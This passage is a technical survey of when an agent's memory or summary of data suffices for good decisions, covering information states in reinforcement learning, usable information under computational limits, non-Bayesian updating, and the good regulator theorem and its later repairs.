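The possible loss depends heavily on the discount factor γ. If predicted and actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, span(V) is at most 1/(1 − γ). With ε = δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.2 out of a maximum total of 10, or 2%. With γ = 0.99, it is 20 out of 100, or 20%.

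For tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the bound is twice the sum of the errors at each step. In the corridor, a memory without the arrow predicts a reward of 1/2 for either turn, while the true reward is 0 or 1. The error is 1/2 at the junction and zero everywhere else, so the bound is 1. An agent that always turns left loses exactly 1 when the arrow points right.

Other work adapts this approach to running summaries. *MaxIM* (2026) bounds the lost value using the information about a target that the full history provides beyond the summary. *AURA* (2026) applies Subramanian and colleagues' framework to a robot's fixed-size memory.

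Subramanian and colleagues turned the two conditions into a training method. A recurrent network summarizes the history and learns to predict the reward and the next observation, while a second network learns to act. They compared this method with a standard recurrent agent on 11 tasks from MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where the agent sees only the 7 × 7 area in front of it. Over five random seeds, the new method did better on most tasks. It failed to learn two tasks in which stepping into lava ends the episode. The standard agent failed on four tasks that require finding keys and opening doors.

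The two agents also learned how to act by different methods, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the memory. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes a test that comes closer to doing so. Adding a similar prediction task to an existing algorithm improved its results in the larger MiniGrid worlds. Adding the task to another type of algorithm, which can access the hidden state during training, made no measurable difference.

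### Are belief states practical or necessary?

Belief states are often impractical. An environment with 30 hidden yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible states, and a general belief assigns a probability to each. Finding the best policy is also hard. Subramanian and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Sinha and Mahajan note that updating a belief requires a model of the environment, which an agent that is still learning does not have.

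They are often unnecessary too. The machine's owner can follow the best maintenance schedule using two numbers, without calculating a probability. Someone who knows how the machine wears could work out the belief from those numbers, but that doesn't mean the owner has done so. If an agent updates its memory step by step, optimal behaviour requires that memory to distinguish two histories whenever, in some later situation, they would have no optimal action in common. This is a weaker requirement than storing a posterior.

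A short window of recent observations is sometimes almost as good as the full history. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves, under one assumption, that the belief based on the last l steps is within (1 − κ)ˡ of the full belief in total variation. With κ = 0.2, a 20-step window gives an error of at most about 0.012. But in some environments κ must be tiny. In a 50-step version of the corridor, the belief based on the last 49 observations has an error of 1/2 about the arrow, so κ could be at most about 0.014.

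An agent that drops the belief without a suitable replacement can lose much of the achievable value. Sinha and Mahajan describe a row of numbered cells, each with one correct action out of two. The correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one gives −1 and sends it back to the start. The second action is correct only in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time. The agent sees one of two colours, which don't reveal its position. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best fixed rule from colours to actions has a value of about 4.0, while an agent that counts its steps reaches the maximum of 10.

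When a memory is not an information state, acting at random can also help. In another of their examples, the agent observes nothing and has no memory. Its best fixed policy is to choose one of two actions with probability about 0.39 at every step, which earns more than always choosing either action. With an information state, some deterministic rule is always optimal.

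## Information that a bounded reasoner can use

An agent can use an information state to choose the best action only if it can work out which action that is. Blackwell's theorem assumes that the agent can apply any function to its representation, however long the calculation takes.

### Sufficient but unreadable

RSA encryption shows why this assumption matters. The recipient publishes two numbers, for example 33 and 3. To send a message between 0 and 32, anyone can cube it and keep the remainder after division by 33, so the message 2 becomes 8 and the message 5 becomes 26. No two messages give the same result. The recipient, who knows that 33 is 3 × 11, can calculate that raising the result to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder recovers the message. Anyone can factor 33, but if the primes have hundreds of digits, no publicly known method lets an outsider factor their product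 in a reasonable time.

Suppose the state is the message. The public key and the ciphertext determine it exactly, so together they are sufficient and have zero deficiency. Yet an outsider who can't decrypt the ciphertext may as well have a blank page. (If only a few messages are possible, the outsider can encrypt each one and compare. Practical systems prevent this by adding random digits.)

Soltanalian (2026), in *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, states the gap as a theorem. The theorem assumes that *one-way permutations* exist, which nobody has proved. These functions rearrange the strings of n bits and are easy to compute but hard to reverse. One agent stores a random string X, and another stores f(X), where f is such a function. Each stored string is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's order ranks them as equal. Later, someone picks a random set of positions and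 asks whether X has an odd number of 1s there. The agent with X can count them, but any polynomial-time agent with f(X) is wrong essentially half the time.

The proof uses a 1989 theorem by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, which shows that anyone who could answer such questions noticeably better than chance could recover X. In the simplest case, an agent that always answers correctly could recover the whole string by answering questions about one position at a time.

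A sufficient statistic can be computationally hard to use even when nobody has tried to hide the information in it. Montanari (2014), in *Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics*, considers networks of variables that each equal 0 or 1. Known couplings make neighbouring variables tend to differ, and each variable i has an unknown bias θᵢ, to be estimated from many samples of the whole network. Because the model is an exponential family, the sample averages of the variables are together sufficient for the biases. But for some networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the biases from these averages unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

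With the raw samples, a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the parameters θᵢ. Once the neighbours' values are known, the log-odds that variable i is 1 are a known number plus θᵢ, so we can estimate θᵢ from how often the variable is 1 when its neighbours have particular values. This method needs to know which values occurred together, and the averages discard that information. Because the averages are sufficient, some table K can rebuild an equivalent dataset from them, but Montanari points out that sampling from K can be computationally hard.

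### Measuring usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a reader. The reader has a family V of predictors, each of which maps an input x to a probability distribution f[x] over the outcome Y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest expected log loss within the family:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

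where "inf" is the lowest value that the predictors can reach or approach. If H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity without any input, the *predictive V-information* is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The family must allow the reader to ignore the input, so this difference is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains.

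Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let Y be their parity, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The reader is a logistic model, which sets the log-odds of Y to w₀ + w₁A + w₂B. The average log-odds over the two cases with Y = 1 equal the average over the two cases with Y = 0, whatever the weights. The model therefore can't raise one average without raising the other, so its best prediction is always a probability of 1/2. The V-information from A and B to Y is zero, although the two bits determine Y.

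Adding the product AB as a third input lets a logistic model get arbitrarily close to certainty about Y, because Y = A + B − 2AB.

| What the reader receives | Mutual information with Y | V-information for a logistic reader | Lowest error rate for a logistic reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 25% |
| AB only | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 25% |
| A, B and AB | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% |

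Multiplying the bits creates no Shannon information but raises the V-information from 0 to 1, so the data-processing inequality fails for V-information. AB alone has more V-information than the original pair, even though it discards most of what A and B reveal about Y. Similarly, Xu and colleagues note that decrypting a message increases the information a language model can use.

The last column shows that an input with zero V-information can still be useful for some decisions. A logistic reader that guesses Y = 1 unless both bits are 0 is right in three cases out of four. Log loss penalizes the probabilities behind this guess because they increase the loss in the fourth case by more than they reduce it in the other three. A representation that loses nothing under log loss loses nothing under any loss if the reader is unrestricted, but for a restricted reader each loss has to be checked separately.

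*Pointwise* V-information applies the same comparison to a single case, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can be negative. A reader who sees only AB = 0 gives Y = 1 a probability of 2/3. If both bits are 0, this reader would have predicted Y better by ignoring the input, so the pointwise value is negative, at about −0.6 bits.

V-information also depends on direction. If h is a one-way function and V contains the polynomial-time predictors, X gives far more usable information about h(X) than h(X) gives about X. V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for predictor families of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks like 1/√N with N samples, even for high-dimensional data.

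For a trained network, the reader may be a later layer or a probe. A network can hold a lot of information about a label that a simple reader can't extract, so *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses V-information to compare representations.

### Representations made for a particular reader

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, design representations with the reader in mind. They describe a game in which Bob trains a representation Z of the input X, and Alice then trains a classifier on Z to predict the label Y. Alice can choose only classifiers from a family V. Bob's representation should meet two conditions:

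- It is *V-sufficient* if it maximizes I_V(Z → Y), so that some classifier in V predicts as well as possible.
- It is *V-minimal* if, in addition, it gives classifiers in V as little as possible with which to tell apart inputs that have the same label.

Extra detail is harmless to an agent that knows the true probabilities, but Alice learns from a finite sample and could use that detail to memorize the training examples. Dubois and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and both conditions hold, every classifier in V that best fits the training data also has the lowest possible expected loss on new data.

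To approximate this, Bob trains the representation to predict the label. He also trains extra classifiers from V to learn arbitrary labels within each class, and the training objective penalizes the representation when these classifiers succeed.

In image-classification experiments, Alice did best when Bob maximized usable information for her own family of classifiers. She did worst when he prepared the representation for a more powerful family, because her classifiers couldn't separate the classes. Another experiment compared ways for Bob to prevent memorization. The worst case in its results table is a classifier that the researchers trained to fit the training data but do badly on the test data.

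| Bob's method | Average log loss | Worst-case log loss |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 4.62 | 10.23 |
| Dropout | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Variational information bottleneck | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| Decodable bottleneck, smaller family than Alice's | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Decodable bottleneck, larger family than Alice's | 1.74 | 1.94 |
| Decodable bottleneck, Alice's family | 1.38 | 1.41 |

The game suits the method, but in ordinary training, which fits the representation and the classifier together, the method did slightly worse than dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

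Dubois and colleagues also trained 562 convolutional networks and measured how well each network's last layers could learn arbitrary labels from its internal representation. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the gap between training and test accuracy, compared with 0.39 for the best of four earlier measures on the same networks. Using a larger family of classifiers than the network's own last layers gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.48, which the theory doesn't predict.

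### Structure that a learner can extract

V-information needs a label to predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead measure how much structure a learner with limited computing time can find in a source of data, whatever its later task. Take all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

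where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, and its expected log loss is their *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the regularities worth writing into a program, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

Pure noise has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program describes its distribution. The same is true of a pseudorandom generator's output for any polynomial-time observer. If a generator turns a secret k-bit seed into n bits, the Shannon entropy of its output is at most k, but the time-bounded entropy is close to n. To this observer, the deterministic calculation therefore appears to have created information.

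Other calculations create learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict cellular automata, in which each cell in a row of 0s and 1s repeatedly updates by a fixed rule based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, the network had to predict the row 48 steps later. In Shannon's theory, this task has zero uncertainty because the starting row determines the result. The networks quickly learned rule 15, which has a simple repeating pattern, and made no progress on rule 30, which is effectively random for them. Only rule 54, which mixes disorder with recognizable patterns, had high epiplexity, and the networks' loss on it kept falling as computing power increased.

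The order of the data can matter too. A network can be trained on records of chess games that put the final board either after the moves or before them. Both orders have the same Shannon information, but with enough computing power, putting the board first gave higher epiplexity, perhaps because recovering the moves requires a deeper model of the game.

These figures are estimates. A simple method takes the area under the training loss curve above its final level, and usually gives results several times larger than those from a more rigorous method, although the two tend to rank datasets in the same order. Unlike sufficiency, epiplexity doesn't refer to a state or a loss, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any given task. Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to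 markets, notes that a simulated crisis can teach a risk model a lot, but that its epiplexity can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code.

### Readers who update wrongly

An agent may also draw the wrong conclusion from a signal it can read. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, asks when such an agent still benefits from more information. In the model, the agent's belief is a fixed function of the correct posterior. The agent chooses the action that looks best under that belief, but its expected payoff depends on the correct probabilities.

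In one of the paper's examples, a bet pays 20 in state 1 and loses 30 in state 0, while declining pays nothing. The prior probability of state 1 is 1/2, and betting is worthwhile if the probability is above 3/5. A detailed signal gives posteriors of 0, 5/8 and 7/8, each a third of the time. A coarse signal merges the last two into a posterior of 3/4. An underreacting agent moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior.

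| Agent | Expected payoff with coarse signal | Expected payoff with detailed signal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Underreacting | 5.00 | 4.58 |

With the coarse signal, the underreacting agent believes 5/8 when it should believe 3/4, and correctly bets. With the detailed signal, it believes 9/16 when it should believe 5/8, and wrongly declines, so the extra information makes it worse off. It is still better off than with no signal, as earlier work had shown for underreaction in general. Overreaction is more dangerous because an agent that believes 5/8 when the correct posterior is 9/16 takes a losing bet that it would have declined without the signal.

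*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) gives a general explanation of why better data can hurt an agent that isn't Bayesian. Better data never hurt a Bayesian, because the lowest expected loss is a concave function of the posterior. An agent that follows some other fixed rule makes mistakes at certain posteriors, so its expected loss may not be concave, and better data can lead it to those posteriors more often.

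Suppose an agent's belief is a fixed function of the correct posterior. Whitmeyer's main theorem shows that Bayes' law is then the only updating rule under which a more informative experiment never hurts in any decision problem and, if it is strictly more informative, helps in at least one. If we drop the requirement that it help in at least one problem but require the function to be continuous, the only alternative with three or more states is to hold the same belief whatever happens. With two states, an agent can also cap its beliefs, for example by keeping its probabilities between 10% and 90%.

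The theorem doesn't show that every agent that benefits from information must be Bayesian. Whitmeyer gives a counterexample, a rule whose caps loosen as the experiment becomes more informative. It meets both requirements, but the belief it produces depends on the whole experiment, not just on the correct posterior. The theorem also leaves out a reader who can't decrypt a message. The message and its ciphertext lead to the same correct posterior, so any agent in Whitmeyer's class would respond to both the same way.

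### A computational version of Blackwell's theorem

De Heide's equivalence between sufficiency and unchanged Bayes risk allows every decision rule and every garbling table K. A computational version would allow only those that an efficient program can carry out. It would also have to replace equal distributions with distributions that no efficient test can tell apart.

Suppose an agent receives 256 bits that are truly random in state 0 and come from a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed in state 1. An agent with unlimited time can check every seed and identify the state almost perfectly. If the generator is secure, an agent with realistic computing power can do little better than guess. Blackwell's order ranks this signal above one that carries no information, but a computational order should treat the two as almost equal.

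One direction of the theorem still holds for bounded agents. Suppose an efficient program turns observations from P into observations that no efficient test can tell from those of Q, even when the test knows the state. An agent with P can run this program and then apply any efficient rule designed for Q. Its expected loss can't be noticeably higher than the rule's loss with Q, because calculating the loss would then be an efficient test that distinguishes the two. This argument requires that the loss be easy to compute and that the program and the rule together still count as efficient. Polynomial-time programs meet the second condition, but the logistic readers of A and B don't if the program includes multiplication.

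Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, find a similar condition without limits on computation. They characterize every comparison of experiments that, like Blackwell's, can be described in terms of either value or information. In any such comparison, two permitted changes in belief made in succession must together count as a permitted change. For agents that follow Bayes' rule, this condition rules out every order that ranks more pairs than Blackwell's, including Lehmann's order for monotone problems. Restricting the decision problems is therefore not enough to produce a new theorem of the same form.

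The other direction is harder. It has to start from good performance on every loss and produce one efficient garbling. Cryptographers have proved a special case. An agent sees X in full and wants to imitate a signal Z of ℓ bits that depends on X. Without time limits, this is easy if the agent knows the probability of each signal given X. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) gives a corrected version of a theorem by Dimitar Jetchev and Krzysztof Pietrzak. Some simulator can fool every test of size s, up to an error of ε, and the size of the simulator is at most of the order of

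s · 2⁴ˡ / ε⁴

where the l in the exponent is the signal length ℓ.

The proof resembles Börgers's two-player game argument. *A Time-Success Ratio Analysis of wPRF-based Leakage-Resilient Stream Ciphers* (2015) sets out the steps for a closely related result. Because each test has a simulator that fools it, a random mixture of simulators fools them all. A limited number of draws from this mixture does almost as well, so the final simulator stays a manageable size.

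The guarantee allows the simulator to be much larger than the tests. For a one-bit signal and an error of 0.1, the bound on the simulator's size is about 160,000 times the size of the tests, up to a constant factor. For a ten-bit signal and the same error, it is about 10¹⁶ times their size. An agent that can only just run the tests may therefore be unable to run the simulator.

Other results also solve only part of the problem. Omniprediction covers many losses at once, but only in comparison with a chosen class of rules. *Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency* (2018) calls a statistic computationally sufficient if every procedure in a chosen collection is essentially a function of it. This definition concerns which parts of the data the procedures use and doesn't limit their running time.

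Le Cam's approximate comparison has the same computational gap. *Computationally efficient reductions between some statistical models* (Lou, Bresler and Pananjady, 2024) gives an example of two experiments that are close in Le Cam distance although, under standard conjectures, no polynomial-time program can turn one into the other. It also constructs efficient programs for several common models. One turns a reading with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, into approximately one with Gaussian noise, without knowing the true value. Some privacy systems protect data by adding Laplace noise and others by adding Gaussian noise, so this program could convert the first kind of output into the second without access to the original data.

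## The argument that a regulator must store a model

The results so far show which decisions a given summary of the data supports. Regulator theorems instead assume that a system controls something well and show what the system must contain.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known regulator theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic" with the system it regulates. They concluded that a brain that efficiently keeps its owner alive must learn by forming models of its environment.

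They proved something much narrower. In their setup, a system has a state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two determine an outcome Z. The regulator is optimal if the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is 0 if the action matches the state and 1 if it doesn't. A regulator that always matches the state brings the entropy to zero. So does one that never matches it, because low entropy only requires the outcome to be predictable, whether or not it is good.

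Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator isn't optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can always take the same one without loss. The simplest optimal regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

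If the outcome depends only on the action, a regulator that always chooses 0 is optimal. It also counts as a model of any system, because a constant is a function of the state. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) points this out and calls the theorem correct but trivial. The proof also lets the action depend directly on the state, so the regulator does not have to infer the state. Conant and Ashby concede that other optimal regulators may not be models, although they call these "unnecessarily complex".

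*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) first repairs the part about inference. It assumes that the regulator sees only data x about the state and maximizes expected utility. Two observations that give the same posterior then pose the same decision problem, so a regulator that doesn't vary its actions needlessly responds to both in the same way, which makes its action a function of the posterior.

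*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the same result for regulators that minimize entropy. This case is harder because the best action after one observation can depend on what the regulator does after others. But if a regulator divides its choices between two actions, the entropy of the outcome is a concave function of the proportions, so the regulator can do at least as well by always choosing one of them.

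These results concern only how a regulator responds to its inputs. Someone could identify the coin from three flips by looking up the answer in a list of the eight possible sequences. The answers are a function of the posterior, but using the list doesn't require calculating it. *Has anybody used quantification over utility functions* notes that an optimal policy that builds no model may be far simpler than one that does. Wentworth needed a second theorem to reach a conclusion about what a regulator stores.

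### The repaired theorem

In the second theorem, an agent sees data x about a state θ and keeps a memory M(x). It then learns its task y, and has to choose an action using only M(x) and y. The task determines the utility of each action in each state, but gives no evidence about the state. The theorem has four premises:

1. The agent takes the best action for every observation and every task.
2. The data arrive before the agent knows the task, and only the memory carries them forward.
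3. The memory holds as little information as optimal play allows.
4. For any two observations with different posteriors, the best actions differ in at least one task.

Assume for now that there is always exactly one best action. The conclusion is that the memory separates observations exactly as the posterior does:

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(θ | x) = P(θ | x′) for every θ

To prove it, suppose first that x and x′ have different posteriors. Some task then requires different actions after x and x′. If the memory were the same for both, the agent would act the same way after both and choose wrongly after at least one. Since the agent acts optimally, the memory must differ.

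Now suppose x and x′ have the same posterior. In every task, each action then has the same expected utility after x as after x′, so the best action is also the same. If the memory had different values for x and x′, the agent could merge them and do just as well. Merging two values lowers the entropy of the memory, so the smallest possible memory must have the same value for x and x′.

For example, suppose the data are three flips of the coin from the drawer, and the tasks are the three yes-or-no questions with thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. These questions separate all four posteriors, so the smallest memory that allows optimal play is the count of heads. The count has an entropy of 1.99 bits, compared with 2.88 bits for the full sequence.

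### Where Blackwell's theorem comes in

The premise about varied tasks does the work of "every decision problem" in Blackwell's theorem. If the agent may face any decision about θ, the premise holds automatically. To see this, take two different posteriors p and q, and consider a bet that pays

p(θ) − q(θ) − k

in state θ. Without the constant k, the average payment is higher under p than under q, and the difference is the sum of the squares (p(θ) − q(θ))². If k is halfway between the two averages, an agent with posterior p should accept the bet and an agent with posterior q should decline it. This is the hyperplane argument from the proof of Blackwell's theorem, applied to two points.

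The first half of Wentworth's proof then shows that the memory is sufficient, and the second half shows that it is minimal. With finitely many states, the posterior is also a minimal sufficient statistic, so the memory and the posterior must be the same up to a change of labels.

However, the premise requires much less than every decision problem. For the coins, three questions are enough, and so is a single task scored by log loss, because each separates all the posteriors. A long list of similar tasks may not separate them.

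When actions can tie for best, the premise must require a task in which the two observations have no best action in common. It is not enough for their sets of best actions to differ. With two flips, the three posteriors all have different sets of best answers, yet an agent can name the coin optimally from the first flip alone. Wentworth avoids this complication by assuming that the best strategy is unique.

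### Relaxing the premises

Without the penalty on memory, an agent could keep the raw data. Storing the whole sequence of flips allows optimal play in every task about the coin and takes only 0.89 bits more than storing the count. An agent that can easily store the sequence therefore does not need to organize its data into anything like a posterior.

The theorem's conclusion also fails if the penalty for using memory is high enough. Suppose the three questions are equally likely. Keeping the majority instead of the count saves 0.99 bits and raises the average loss by about 0.0094. If the penalty per bit is more than about 0.0095 in units of loss, the agent does better by keeping only the majority, which merges different posteriors. The theorem requires an agent that saves memory only when this doesn't make any decision worse.

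The order of events matters because an agent that knows its task in advance can store its answer. For a yes-or-no question this takes at most one bit, however complicated the posterior. An agent needs no memory if it can look at the data again when the task arrives, or if the message that announces the task also reveals the coin.

With fewer tasks, a coarser memory is enough. If the agent never faces the threshold of 0.1, it can store zero heads and one head as the same state, since it shouldn't act on either count at the other two thresholds.

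Optimal play is the least realistic premise, and we can calculate how much relaxing it weakens the conclusion. A nearly optimal agent can merge two observations if doing so increases its average loss by less than its shortfall from the optimum. With three equally likely questions, merging two heads with three, or zero with one, increases the average loss the least, by about 0.0047. An agent closer than this to the optimum must still separate all four counts.

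If each of the outer two questions comes up only 1% of the time, the least harmful merger lowers the average score by just 0.00014. Keeping only the majority lowers it by twice as much, 0.00028, although this discards half of the memory. A high average score therefore shows that the agent keeps the distinctions that matter often and by a large amount, but it shows little about those that matter only in rare tasks.

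### Where are the probabilities?

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), by paulom, places Wentworth's theorem within an ordering like Blackwell's. The ordering compares two memories on all tasks whose utility depends only on the action and θ. One memory is at least as good as the other in every such task exactly when garbling can turn the first memory's table P(m | θ), where m is the memory's value, into the second's.

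This can hold even when the second memory can't be computed from the first. If one agent remembers only the first of three coin flips and another remembers only the last, neither can work out the flip the other remembers. But both memories have the same table for the coin, so they are equally good for every decision about it.

Wentworth's memory is the smallest that is at least as good as every other. A memory with fewer values than there are posteriors must merge two different posteriors, and the agent then does worse on some task. paulom shows that when the agent doesn't have room for that many values, there is in general no single best memory of a given size. For the three flips, for example, neither recording the majority nor recording whether all three were heads is better for every decision. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that agents with too little memory will converge on the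 same simplified model.

The analysis also corrects Wentworth's claim that, under the theorem, the memory "definitely has to store exactly the posterior", apart from how it is encoded. In paulom's view, the memory holds only the grouping of observations. The probabilities attached to the groups belong jointly to the memory and the policy, the rule that turns a memory and a task into an action.

Suppose a second drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads with probability 1/10 and one that lands heads with probability 9/10. Each head multiplies the odds on the 9/10 coin by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After three flips, the posterior again depends only on the number of heads, and each count gives a different posterior. The smallest memory that allows the best choice in every decision about the coin is therefore the same for both drawers.

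| Heads (memory) | Posterior, coins 1/4 and 3/4 | Posterior, coins 1/10 and 9/10 | Act at 0.05? | Act at 0.5? | Act at 0.8? | Act at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.001 | No | No | No | No |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.100 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes | First drawer no, second yes | No |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who found the number 2 in the agent's memory could not tell whether the right probability was 3/4 or 9/10. The rule for updating the memory wouldn't help, since it adds one for each head in both cases. The policy differs between the cases, because it must respond differently to two heads when the threshold is 0.8.

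The number 2 is "isomorphic" to the posterior only in the sense that someone who knows the prior and the coins can translate one into the other. The translation doesn't depend on the flips, so a designer can build it into the policy in advance. paulom concludes that an agent as a whole must contain the full posterior if it can play optimally for every possible utility.

That conclusion needs more than Wentworth's premise about varied tasks. Suppose the only thresholds are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. They separate the four posteriors for either drawer, so all of Wentworth's premises hold. But the correct answers are the same for both drawers, so the memory and policy together show only that the probability after two heads is between 0.5 and 0.95, not whether it is 3/4 or 9/10. An agent for either drawer could consist of a counter and a table of twelve yes-or-no answers, with no stored probabilities.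 Determining the exact probabilities would require every threshold, or a task such as stating a probability under log loss.

### What is worth modelling?

For any detail in the data, some utility function makes it worth keeping, such as the payoff of a bet on that detail. If the tasks could be about anything, the agent would therefore have to keep all its data. Wentworth's theorem avoids this because its tasks concern only θ. When θ is the type of coin, for example, the tasks can't include a bet on the order of the flips. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which features of the world an agent will model, because whoever applies it chooses those features by picking θ and the tasks.

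*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that agents often need less than a model of the world. An agent can maximize expected utility with a model of the outcomes or with a model of the utility alone. For example, an agent that sees the full state of its environment may learn how much reward to expect from each state and use these values to improve its actions, while "the model of the environment itself does not seem so important". On this view, regulator theorems don't conflict with the success of model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns values or actions without learning to predict its environment.

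The post calls a model of the utility "minimally sufficient", but choosing the best action can require less. At a threshold of 1/2, the expected loss from acting is (1 − p)/2, where p is the posterior probability that the coin is heads-heavy. This loss is different for each of the four counts, so an agent must distinguish all four to track it, but needs only the majority to choose the best action.

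When the tasks are varied enough for Wentworth's theorem, both views lead to the same grouping of observations. A memory that preserves the expected utility of every action in every task also preserves the best actions, so it must separate all the posteriors. The remaining disagreement is about whether the agent attaches a distribution over states or a list of expected utilities to each group, and the theorem is compatible with either. In a comment on the post, Wentworth fully endorsed its view of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" endorsed it even for his own version.

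### Weaker premises, weaker models

Three works from 2025 do without most of Wentworth's premises, including the penalty on memory and the varied tasks, but each uses a weaker definition of a model.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the agent succeed. The agent and environment are deterministic machines that affect each other step by step. Some combinations of the agent's internal state and the environment's state are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of acceptable combinations that the two machines never leave once they are in it.

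An observer can then interpret each internal state as a belief. When the agent is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that appear together with x in the set. These beliefs also update consistently. If someone starts with the belief for x, works out where the agent's action could lead, and rules out whatever conflicts with the next sensor reading, every remaining possibility lies within the belief for the agent's new state, because otherwise the two machines could leave the set.

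Under Virgo and colleagues' definition, even a room thermostat has a model, though a commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objects that it regulates temperature without modelling anything. Suppose the room warms by 1°C per step when the heater is on and cools by 1°C per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 20°C or below, switches it off at 24°C or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If temperatures from 19°C to 25°C are acceptable, one suitable set pairs "on" with 19–23°C and "off" with 21–25°C. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19°C and 23°C.

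The observer could also choose a smaller set, in which "on" goes with 20–23°C and "off" with 21–24°C, and the same thermostat would then have different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. They also accept that some models are trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one internal state, so its belief about the door never changes. Their theorem covers every good regulator because it uses such a weak notion of a model. Wentworth's theorem covers far fewer agents, but restricts what their memories can be.

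Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, defines a model as information that two programs share, one for the world W and one for the regulator R. Let K(W) be the length in bits of the shortest program for W, and let K(W, R) be the length of the shortest program for both. The shared information is then

s = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

The regulator succeeds if the world's output has a shorter description with the regulator on than with it off. Call the difference Δ. Ruffini gives every program a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of length, and proves that, given the observed output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

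C × 2^(s − Δ)

where C is a constant. Suppose the output takes 1,000 bits to describe with the regulator off and 100 with it on, so that Δ is 900. A pair that shares only 880 bits then has a probability of at most C/2²⁰, or about a millionth of C. Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes it very likely that the regulator contains information about the world. The shortest description of a string can't be computed in general, so in practice Ruffini suggests comparing the sizes of compressed files.

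The bound doesn't support this conclusion. The proof drops a factor of 2^(−K(R)) from a sharper bound. The term s can't exceed K(R) by more than a constant, because the regulator can't share more information than it contains. With the factor restored, the bound is therefore at most about C × 2^(−Δ) for every pair, however much they share. A regulator that only presses a mute button is a counterexample to the general idea. It turns a complicated sound into silence, which makes Δ large, but it contains almost no information about the sound.

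*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) uses a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd described in the early 2000s. An environment starts in state X, an agent takes action A, and the environment ends in state Y. The agent is "blind" if its action is independent of X. The theorem is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind agent could achieve from any starting distribution. If an agent reduces the entropy by more than B, its actions must carry at least that many extra bits of information about the environment. Earplugs reduce noise blindly. Noise-cancelling headphones do better, but they have to detect the incoming sound in order to produce the opposite wave.

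The bound applies to every agent, optimal or not, but it can be loose. In one of the post's examples, a computer picks a random string of five bits and the agent enters a string of its own. The output is 00000 if the two match and the computer's string otherwise. The output's entropy starts at 5 bits, and the best blind choice lowers it to 4.94. An agent that sees the first two bits can lower it to 4.64, and one that sees all five can lower it to zero.

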